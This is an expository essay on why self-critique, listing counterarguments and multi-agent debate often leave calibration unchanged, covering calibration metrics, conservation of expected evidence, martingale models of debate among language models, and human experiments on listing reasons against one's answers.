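# When self-critique and counterarguments leave calibration unchanged, in people and in language models

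## Calibration and the ways it can stay unchanged

Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. When a calibrated person gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Most people are not calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed research going back to 1906 and found overconfidence in most tasks, meaning that people's average confidence was higher than the share of answers they got right. Language models also tend to be overconfident after their developers have trained them to converse.

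People and language models are often advised to list the reasons they might be wrong before settling on a confidence level. This is meant to lower their confidence to match their accuracy. Sometimes it does, but often nothing changes, and occasionally the original belief gets stronger. One possible cause is anchoring, the pull of a starting value or earlier answer on a later judgement. Someone who has already said they are 90% sure may treat every objection as a reason for only a small correction to that figure.

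The advice has several versions. Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to think of reasons why one's judgement might be wrong or another answer might be right. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why. In self-critique, a language model reviews its own answer without new outside information. In a debate, two or more models argue for different answers or criticize each other's, then either revise their answers or let a judge choose. In all of these, an objection is any reason against one's own answer, forecast or plan, whoever produces it.

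The matter is live because leading models still guess a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, runs a test of 3,000 factual questions on which a model can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, refusals included. In October 2026 the rates in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI at their highest effort setting. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, so knowing more has not meant guessing less.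 (These rates do not compare directly with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set.)

A hallucination rate is only a rough sign of poor calibration, because the test records whether a model answers but not the probability it assigns to its answer. A model that answered every question, and gave 10% confidence to guesses that were right 10% of the time, would have a hallucination rate of 100% and still be well calibrated.

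### The measures

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to an answer being right or an event happening. Experimenters measure it in different ways. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person is asked whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, picks the more likely option, and then states a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. For language models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used the probability that the model put on each answer letter of a multiple-choice test, and in other runs asked the model for a percentage or for a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

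One wrong answer at 70% confidence doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated, so measuring calibration takes many answers. The usual method is to group the answers by confidence (for example, all those between 60% and 69%), calculate the share that is correct in each group, and plot that share against the group's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated person and below it for an overconfident one.

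Suppose, then, that someone answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. Average confidence is 0.20 above the share right. The expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure in work on language models, is the average size of that gap over all the groups, without regard to its sign:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − rₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of that group's answers that are right, and rₖ the group's average confidence. A lower ECE is better. The 100 answers form one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

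The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does not require grouping the answers. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Again, lower is better. At 90% confidence, each right answer scores 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average over 70 right and 30 wrong answers is 0.25.

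Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split this score into three parts in the early 1970s. When there is one confidence per answer, and every answer in a group has the same confidence, the split is

Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²

with a for the overall share of right answers. The term a(1 − a) depends only on how many answers are right, and comes to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle term is calibration, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.2² = 0.04. The last term is resolution. It grows as the groups differ more from one another in how often they are right, and it lowers the score. One group cannot differ from itself, so resolution in the example is zero, and 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 gives back the 0.25.

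Resolution is close to what psychologists and computer scientists call discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who says 90% every time scores 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 20 points from all of them doesn't change it. Unlike resolution, it reflects whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. A person whose most confident answers were reliably wrong would have high resolution but an AUROC below 0.5.

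Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, points out that either calibration or discrimination can be excellent while the other is very poor. Suppose the person in the example cuts their confidence in every answer to 70%. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.21, but nobody can tell from the confidence levels which 30 answers to distrust. Now suppose a critique finds serious objections to 30 answers, 20 of them wrong and 10 right. One third of these flagged answers are right, compared with 60 of the other 70. If the person sets their confidence in each group to the proportion that is right, the ECE is still zero, but the Brier score drops to 0.152 and the AUROC rises to 0.76.

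| Confidence in the 100 answers | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All at 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All at 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 30 flagged answers at 33%, the rest at 86% | 70% | 0 | 0.152 | 0.76 |
| 30 flagged answers at 67%, the rest at 100% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

### Four results that can all read as "no change"

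An experimenter who asks for objections and then finds calibration no better may be looking at any of four quite different things.

The simplest way for calibration to stay unchanged is for confidence to stay unchanged. The person or model produces objections and still says 90%. To show this, an experimenter needs the confidence in each answer before and after the critique, because the average can stay the same while confidence in individual answers changes a lot. In the bottom row of the table, the critique lowered confidence in the flagged answers to 67% and raised it to 100% in the rest, so average confidence is still 90% and the ECE is still 0.20. A paper that reported only those two figures would make the critique look useless, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but raised confidence too much in the answers it didn't flag.

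Calibration scores can also stay the same because confidence moved past the right value. If confidence in the 100 answers, 70 of which are right, drops from 90% to 50%, overconfidence of 0.20 becomes underconfidence of 0.20, and the ECE and the Brier score don't change. Lichtenstein and colleagues remarked that none of the calibration measures they reviewed distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence, and the ECE doesn't either. Reporting average confidence minus the share right, with its sign, shows which one is present. This matters because objections that had no effect would need to be stronger, while these needed to be weaker.

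Pooling people can make even the signed gap misleading. If half the participants stay at 90% confidence and half drop to 50%, and everyone is right 70% of the time, the average gap is zero even though each participant is off by 20 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues insist that calibration is essentially a property of individuals.

Confidence can also shift indiscriminately, by about the same amount on right and wrong answers. Whether this counts as "no change" depends on the measure. The cut from 90% to 70% on every answer reduces ECE to zero but leaves AUROC unchanged. Anyone with a record of the person's past answers could have made the same correction by subtraction, without raising any objection. Shuford and Brown proposed a similar correction in 1975, which fits a straight line to the calibration curve and uses it to adjust the person's numbers. Such corrections can't pick out the doubtful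 answers, and in the example picking them out lowers the Brier score by more (0.058) than perfect calibration alone does (0.04).

Finally, the answers may already have been well calibrated. If the 100 answers start at 70% confidence, the ECE is already zero, and an objection that lowers them all to 60% worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. Only better discrimination could improve the score. Weather forecasters are the standard human example. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated but could not say whether the reason was training, experience or the kind of quantity being forecast.

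Among language models the nearest equivalent is the base model, which is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters. ECEs were 0.04 to 0.10 for six base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models in chat format. When the researchers instead asked the base models to state their confidence as a percentage, ECEs were 0.17 to 0.52. The same model can therefore have almost no room for improvement or a great deal, depending on how its confidence is measured, and a null result is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was.

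### Why a fall in confidence is not enough

Experiments on objections often report that confidence fell. This is frequently an improvement, because overconfidence is both common and large. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected, when people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it 20 to 50% of the time instead of 2%. When people start out this overconfident, almost anything that makes them less confident will improve the ECE for a while.

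A general fall in confidence is, by itself, weak evidence of better calibration. An ideal reasoner would not expect a search for objections to lower its confidence on average, so such a fall suggests either that the earlier confidence was too high or that people are obliging the experimenter. Only accuracy figures can distinguish these explanations. Accuracy may also change, particularly in self-critique, where a model can switch answers. Suppose a model's confidence on each of 100 questions falls from 90% to 80%, while its number of right answers falls from 70 to 60. The model is less confident, but its ECE is still 0.20 and its Brier score has worsened from 0.25 to 0.28.

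Chance also makes calibration harder to measure. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 70% confidence to each of 100 independent answers will get between 61 and 79 of them right about 95% of the time. Small experiments therefore produce gaps of several points between confidence and accuracy even when there is no miscalibration, and researchers can easily miss real improvements of that size.

It is also unclear what caused the fall. Koriat, who co-wrote the 1980 study in which people wrote down reasons for and against their answers, later argued that confidence rests largely on cues such as how quickly and easily an answer came, more than on the content of the reasons. In one experiment he cites, people who had to list four reasons in support of their answer ended up less confident than people who had to list one. Four supporting reasons should be more reassuring than one, so the effort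 of finding them presumably lowered their confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a comparable effect in language models without giving them any reasons. They showed instruction-tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked for confidence in that answer. The same answer appeared, word for word, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Moving it to the user's turn lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked, and lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. They tested every option of four-option questions, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and any general reduction in confidence would improve an overconfident model's ECE. Still, changing only the speaker produced an improvement that one might otherwise credit to a thoughtful critique. An experiment on objections therefore needs a comparison condition in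 which the person or model reconsiders the answer for as long, in the same format, but without an objection.

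## What an objection can do in theory

The rule that an ideal reasoner does not expect to lose confidence by looking for objections follows from one identity in probability theory. Let H be the claim that an answer is right, and let E be the event that a search turns up an objection to it. The search either turns one up or doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

and, by the definition of conditional probability,

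P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the reasoner's confidence before the search. The right side is the average of the two confidence levels the reasoner could end up with, each weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks it is. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky renamed it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and concluded that a reasoner should not expect the evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. If a reasoner's past searches for objections lead them to expect that the next one will leave them less sure, they should lower their confidence before searching.

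Yudkowsky's example of violating conservation of expected evidence comes from a 1631 account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote that accusers took both a bad life and a good life as proof of guilt, reasoning that witches pretend to be good. People can treat objections the same way. If they take finding none as a sign that the answer is sound, and finding some as a sign that they have checked it thoroughly, their confidence rises either way.

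The change in confidence only has to average zero, so its direction can be quite predictable. Abram Demski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), gives the example of a universal law that someone mostly believes. Each observation will very probably raise that belief a little, which balances the small chance of a counterexample that refutes the law. A search for objections to a good answer is often similar, because it will probably find nothing serious, and confidence should then rise slightly.

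### When an objection is informative

An objection should lower confidence only if objections turn up more often for wrong answers than for right ones. The likelihood ratio is the rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones, and an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by this ratio.

Suppose 100 answers each have a confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are right. One critic objects to 95% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, or 19 wrong and 72 right. An answer this critic objects to is still right 72 times out of 91, so confidence in it should fall from 0.80 to 0.79. A more selective critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, or 14 wrong and 16 right. Confidence should fall to 16/30, or 0.53, when this critic objects and rise to 64/70, or 0.91, when it doesn't.

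| Critic objects to | Share of answers that draw an objection | Confidence after an objection | Confidence after none | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no critic) | 0% | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 95% of wrong, 90% of right | 91% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.159 |
| 70% of wrong, 20% of right | 30% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.130 |

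The indiscriminate critic's objections may all be true and well argued. For example, "The question could be a trick" is true of many questions, but it can be raised against right answers about as often as against wrong ones.

An instruction to list three reasons why an answer might be wrong is an extreme case. Everyone who obeys it produces three reasons for every answer, so the likelihood ratio of having three reasons is exactly 1 and confidence should stay at 0.80. An objection that leaves confidence unchanged has therefore not always been ignored. Only the quality of the reasons can be informative, and Demski's advice about listening to a clever arguer applies here. The listener should estimate how convincing a case to expect from someone who was bound to make one, and respond only to how much stronger or weaker the actual case is. Someone who tries hard to list three objections and finds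 them all weak has some reason to become more confident, which an experimenter might record as backfire.

If a reasoner is already calibrated, the selective critic improves only discrimination. Average confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.84 in the right answers and falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in the wrong ones. Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, states a general result of this kind, that evidence never lowers the probability a reasoner expects to give to whichever hypothesis is true. In the example, this probability starts at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the selective critic raises it to 0.74. So, on average, evidence should leave belief in any fixed claim unchanged while bringing belief closer to the truth.

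If a model can switch answers, self-critique can rationally raise its average confidence in the answer it holds, even when its average confidence in a fixed claim stays the same. Suppose a question has two options, the model has a confidence of 0.60 in the first, and the selective critic reviews that answer. If the critic raises no objection, confidence in the first option rises to 0.80. If it objects, that confidence drops to 0.30, and the model switches to the second option with a confidence of 0.70. Average confidence in the first option is still 0.60, but average confidence in the answer the model now holds rises to 0.76.

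### Why real reasoners can still gain

Searching its own memory would not change an ideal reasoner's confidence, because it would already have used everything there. People and language models can gain from the search, partly because they have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. For example, someone who is 90% sure that 7 × 48 is 326 can notice that 7 × 50 is 350 and that taking away 14 leaves 336. Their confidence in 326 should then drop to almost zero, even though they have learned nothing new about the world.

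Recall is also selective. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes confirmation bias as a tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence that favours existing beliefs. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may remember its size and its opera house, and not think of the parliament in Canberra until someone asks why the answer might be wrong. If the first search of memory favoured the answer, a second search for objections partly corrects that bias.

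Reasoners like these will tend to be overconfident, and a search for objections should lower their confidence on average, though it should not for an ideal reasoner. The expected drop can be small. Suppose someone gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, gets 70 right, and then hears from the selective critic. At that confidence they should expect 25 objections, but they get 35. If they apply the likelihood ratio correctly each time, their confidence falls to 72% on the answers that drew an objection, only 40% of which are right, and rises to 96% on the rest. Their average confidence falls from 90% to 87.6%, which removes 2.4 points of a 20-point error, even though the critic is good.

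Most of the available correction comes from noticing the ten surplus objections. A person who does so could infer that 90% was too high to begin with and lower their confidence in every answer, including those that drew no objection. Someone who treats each objection as a fact about one answer won't make that inference. So a large drop in confidence after a single objection suggests that the person has either revised their view of their own reliability or overreacted.

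He et al. turned this principle into a test for language models. They had a judge model read another model's reasoning and estimate, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed at each stage. They then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope is zero for an ideal reasoner. It is negative if a model starts out too extreme in both directions and then corrects itself, because high beliefs fall and low ones rise. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He et al. call entrenchment.

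They tried six models, three kinds of question (forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper) and three prompts. When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 20 points higher gains 2 points more with each step of reasoning. Prompting models to challenge their prior beliefs lowered the slope somewhat on forecasts but hardly changed the overall average (0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without). Style may explain some of this, because a model that hedges at first and then commits would also produce a positive slope. But on forecasts, slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

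Language models don't always show entrenchment, though. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same slope to models that searched a biochemical design space for the best candidate and received new data as they went. Those models over-reacted to the data, and the analysis ruled out entrenchment. He and colleagues had looked mainly at what models do with their own reasoning. The tasks and models differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast would make sense if models rely on their initial view when they have only their own reasoning and over-react to new information from outside.

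### The debate martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain conditions debate doesn't help on average, even though the objections come from other agents. In the debates they studied, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again.

The model is easiest to picture with urns. Each agent has an urn that holds balls for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the balls. To respond, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way of describing uncertainty about probabilities) whose parameters are the ball counts, then picks an answer using those probabilities. Overall, the chance of picking an answer equals its share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for each neighbour's answer, where its neighbours are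 the agents it can see, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents can all see one another's answers, and each urn starts with four balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 0.80, so on average four of the five will give it. After the round, each urn holds ten balls, of which eight, on average, are for the right answer. Belief rises to 0.90 if all five agents were right and falls to 0.70 if only three were, but its expected value is still 0.80.

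In general, let an agent's urn hold S balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and let the agent have n neighbours. The symmetry condition is that the neighbours' average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own. The expected number of new balls for the right answer is then np, and the expected belief after the round is

(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Choi and colleagues' theorem is that each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. They add that a group can still outperform its members by voting. When five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, without any agent changing its answer. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, too, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

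The symmetry condition holds for identical agents who all see one another, for separate groups of such agents, and for an agent that sees only itself. Choi and colleagues call this last case iterative self-refinement, so their theorem also covers self-critique. The condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours. In one of their examples, three agents in a line start at 0.50 and only the one at the left end answers correctly. Their beliefs become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, from left to right. In the next round, the left-hand agent's belief should fall on average, because its neighbour is less sure, and the right-hand agent's should rise. This asymmetry makes the agents' beliefs more alike but doesn't move the group towards the truth.

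The theorem resembles conservation of expected evidence but is stronger. Conservation allows belief in the truth to rise on average, as it did from 0.68 to 0.74 with the selective critic. In the debate model, average belief in the truth can't rise, because the agents' answers depend only on their beliefs and those beliefs are already the same. A neighbour's answer contains no information about what is right that the agent lacks, yet the agent adds a ball as though it did. The same algebra applies to every wrong answer. Much of the conclusion is therefore built into the model, and the theorem is best read as a statement that a debate needs something that accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones.

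### What breaks the martingale

Sharing confidence could help a debate move agents towards the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each agent attach a confidence to its answer, and the other agents add that fraction of a ball instead of a whole one. If right answers have a weight of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, the five agents' expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.80 to about 0.82 in one round. They conclude that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

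Their proof has a gap, because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. The conclusion does hold if the chance that an answer is right never falls as confidence rises, and increases at some levels. A positive correlation between confidence and correctness is not enough. Both conditions require discrimination, meaning that confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Agents who all say 80% and are right 80% of the time are perfectly calibrated, but their answers get equal weight, so the martingale is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues expected untrained models to be overconfident even on wrong answers, so they used reinforcement learning to train models both to express confidence and to use it.

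The other route is to let agents think about what they read. In the model of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, each agent adds balls for its neighbours' answers and also m balls that represent its own private critique of the debate. The advantage of the critique, δ, is the expected number of those balls that go to the right answer, minus the number that would go there if the agent simply repeated its current belief:

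δ = E[critique balls for the right answer] − mp

When the symmetry condition holds and each neighbour's answer counts as one ball, the expected change in belief over a round is δ / (S + m + n), where δ is the critique's advantage. Belief is again a martingale if δ is zero, and belief in the right answer falls on average if δ is negative. To raise that belief on average, the critique must favour the right answer with a probability higher than the agent's current belief in it, not just higher than chance. A critique that favours the right answer 75% of the time will, on average, lower the belief of an agent whose belief is 0.80.

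The gains are also small and shrink quickly. With the same five agents and one critique ball, a critique with an advantage of 0.1 raises belief by 0.9 points in the first round, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the third, because each round adds six balls to the urn and each new ball then changes the mix less. That assumes the advantage stays at 0.1, which requires the critique to improve as the agent does. The agents also read the same text and their answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues put the effective number of voters at N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers. By this formula, five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones.

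Liu and colleagues train for a positive advantage by showing a model two of its own solutions, often with different answers, and rewarding it for a correct final answer. Their mathematical result assumes that this training succeeds, which has to be tested by experiment. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) also rely on an assumption in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, where one leading agent consults others only when it is unsure. They draw on a 2025 model by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a vote if at least one opening answer fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. The guaranteed gain in accuracy is the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted agent then supplies such an answer, and how much seeing that answer raises accuracy. If these were 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain would be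 3 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that consulting the others does no harm when none of them has a good answer.

### What the models leave out

In Choi and colleagues' model, each answer adds one ball, whether it is a proof or a guess. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as a count ignores the order in which agents read the answers and any refinement of beliefs through self-reflection. Liu and colleagues include reflection, but only as a quantity of balls, so their model can't predict which objections will persuade an agent or whether those objections are sound. None of the models includes an agent's tendency to anchor on its own earlier answer, or the opposite tendency to give way to whoever objects.

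The debate models' biggest omission for the study of calibration is stated confidence. In these models, "belief" means the probability that an agent will give a particular answer, so the martingale result is about accuracy. An agent's accuracy can stay at 80%, as the theorem predicts, while the confidence it reports rises from 80% to 95% because the other agents agreed with it.

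## Experiments in which people listed reasons against their answers

Experiments with people record stated confidence, unlike those with debate models. Most work on listing reasons goes back to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which proposed that people are overconfident partly because they look for evidence that favours their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. If so, writing down the evidence against an answer should bring confidence closer to accuracy.

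### The 1980 experiments

In Experiment 1, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, they picked an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. Each of the next ten questions was on its own page, with four boxes for listing reasons for and against each answer. Before choosing an answer and stating a probability, they wrote down every reason they could find, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 7.

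Among the 68 people with usable responses, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, and the calibration term of the Brier score fell from 0.022 to 0.005. The square root of that term, which is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 15 points to 7. Koriat and colleagues counted this among the best calibration they had observed. But they calculated calibration from everyone's pooled answers, so one person's overconfidence could cancel another's underconfidence.

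Lower confidence accounts for only part of the drop in overconfidence. Average confidence fell by 2.3 points, while the share of right answers rose by 4.0. Without the rise in accuracy, overconfidence would have been 6.8 points instead of 2.8. That rise was not statistically significant, so some of it may be due to chance. It may also be real, because writing out the case for both answers before choosing gives people a chance to notice that their first hunch was wrong. Someone who has already committed to an answer might not get that benefit.

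Experiment 2 tested which kind of reason matters. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the usual way. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote reasons, and then stated a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, a second wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. The table gives each figure first without reasons and then with them.

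| What people wrote | People | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (Experiment 1) | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
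| One reason of each kind | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only statistically significant change in Experiment 2 was the fall in the calibration term after people gave one contradicting reason. Koriat and colleagues concluded that giving a supporting reason has no effect because people already think of one unprompted, whereas giving a contradicting reason makes them consider something they would have neglected.

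People found it hard to come up with reasons against their answers. Of the 66 people asked for such reasons, the researchers dropped 11 who had written only or mostly supporting ones. Dropping people who fail at a task can make the task look more effective than it is, but the improvement was still significant with those 11 included.

Experiment 2 is weak evidence that contradicting reasons have a special effect. The bigger problem is the group that wrote one reason of each kind. Koriat and colleagues treated its result as an unexpected failure because the improvement was not significant, but its calibration term fell by 0.006, as much as the contradicting group's. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two groups differ. Confidence also hardly moved in any group, falling by 0.9 points after a contradicting reason, 0.9 after one of each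 and 0.6 after a supporting reason.

The researchers offered two explanations for the disappointing results of the group that wrote both kinds of reason. One was that these people treated the contradicting reason as a qualification of the supporting one. The other was that they wrote their reasons after choosing an answer, whereas people in Experiment 1 had written theirs before. To test the second explanation, the researchers had another 44 people write one reason for each option and only then choose. Calibration didn't improve, but the researchers point out that these people could have silently chosen an answer before writing.

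### Why listing reasons might help

Koriat and colleagues' explanation is that people searching their memory favour reasons for an answer over reasons against one, and that once they have chosen, they disregard whatever contradicts their choice. The lists from Experiment 1 fit both parts of this explanation. Over ten questions, people wrote an average of 18.3 reasons for one answer or the other and 13.4 reasons against, and they rated the supporting reasons as slightly stronger.

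Confidence then depended almost entirely on the strength of the supporting reasons. It correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected answer. For contradicting reasons, the correlations were 0.00 (for the rejected answer) and −0.02 (against the chosen one), so people who wrote a strong objection to their answer were about as confident as people who wrote a weak one.

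Koriat and colleagues proposed that having to write contradicting reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more or less sure of. This would explain how contradicting reasons could improve calibration even if confidence ignores how strong they are. Confidence would fall for right and wrong answers alike, which can reduce overconfidence but does not help anyone pick out the doubtful answers.

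The near-zero correlations could partly be an artefact of people choosing after they wrote their reasons. A strong case against one answer would often have made them choose the other, and would then count as support. In a simple model, the strength of the case for each answer is a random number between 0 and 1, people pick the answer with the stronger case, and their confidence depends on the difference. Confidence then has a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of the winning case and −0.5 with the strength of the losing one, which suggests that a correlation of zero needs some other cause. People may neglect the reasons against their answer, or those who know a subject well may write strong reasons of every kind and also be more confident. Koriat and colleagues pooled all people and questions, so they can't rule out this effect of knowledge.

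Practice and effort are less likely explanations for the improvement in calibration. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so people could have improved with practice, or they could have taken the task more seriously once it involved writing. But either effect would also have helped the group that wrote supporting reasons, which hardly improved.

The instruction may also work as a hint, which is harder to rule out. People who repeatedly have to write why they might be wrong could reasonably infer that the experimenter wants lower confidence ratings. Perceptronics, the research company where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, discussed this in *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Navy on a three-year project. The report plays down the worry at one point, because people had ignored explicit messages that others like them were overconfident. But its summary of another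 experiment suggests that the methods that had worked, including listing contradicting reasons, may have shown people how to change their ratings without giving them a better sense of what they knew.

People can lower their stated confidence without thinking of any objection. In a study that Perceptronics summarizes, eight experts on probability judgement, who knew the research on overconfidence, answered 500 general-knowledge questions and were notably underconfident. Twelve untrained people were overconfident on the same questions.

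### Bringing the other answer to mind

A different explanation is that people judge their chosen answer more or less by itself, and that listing reasons helps by making them think about the other one. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, worked out how much overconfidence such neglect would produce. Let conf(X) be the confidence someone would have in answer X if they considered it alone, as a true-or-false statement, and conf(Y) the same for the other answer. The confidence they report in X is

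conf(X, Y) = conf(X) / [conf(X) + conf(Y)]^w

The exponent w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the other answer, to 1, for someone who gives it full weight. Suppose a person would rate "absinthe is a liqueur" at 0.70 by itself and "absinthe is a precious stone" at 0.60. If they give both answers full weight, they should be 0.70/1.30, or 54%, confident in the liqueur, compared with 70% if they ignore the second answer.

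A confidence of 70% would be correct if the other answer deserved 30% by itself, but the answers that people ignore are stronger than that on average. In McKenzie's main simulation, the strengths of both answers varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.99. Giving the other answer full weight produced no overconfidence, giving it half weight (w = 0.5) produced 3.7 points of overconfidence, and ignoring it produced 11.8. The separate judgements of X and Y were perfectly calibrated throughout.

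On this account, a prompt to consider the other answer should help only people who have been neglecting it. McKenzie checked this with data from simulated medical diagnosis, in which one group already took the alternative diagnosis into account and another underweighted it. Encouragement to consider the alternative cut overconfidence from 21 points to 14 in the group that had underweighted it. In the other group, overconfidence fell from 16 points to 13, which was not a significant change.

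Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, reached a similar view by examining how people answer quiz questions. In their model, a person notices which option feels more familiar, uses it as a cue to search memory, and builds an explanation of why it is true. That explanation usually seems acceptable, so confidence is high, and the person never builds one for the less familiar option. To counter this, the researchers had people choose an answer and then judge each option separately, as if it were the only one. Confidence and overconfidence both fell in two experiments, without anyone having to write an objection.

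*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two cruder reasons why thinking about another answer may also lower confidence. People faced with two opposing possibilities may settle on a point between them, or they may feel less certain overall and move towards the middle of the scale. Either way, a worthless objection could lower confidence as much as a good one, as the near-zero correlations from 1980 would suggest.

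### Attempts to repeat the result

Lichtenstein herself soon failed to reproduce the improvement. In an experiment with Beyth-Marom that Perceptronics summarizes, people answered ten questions, then wrote supporting and contradicting reasons before answering ten more. Writing reasons did not improve calibration. People who saw two possible answers were better calibrated than people who saw one and had to say whether it was true, which fits the idea that people need to think of the other answer.

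Sieck and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers had struggled to replicate the 1980 results, citing Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992). In Fischhoff and MacGregor's study, people forecast events of the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and were about as overconfident as people answering general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty. Perceptronics does not mention any condition in which people listed reasons in its account of that work, so it is hard to tell from the account how closely the attempt followed the original.

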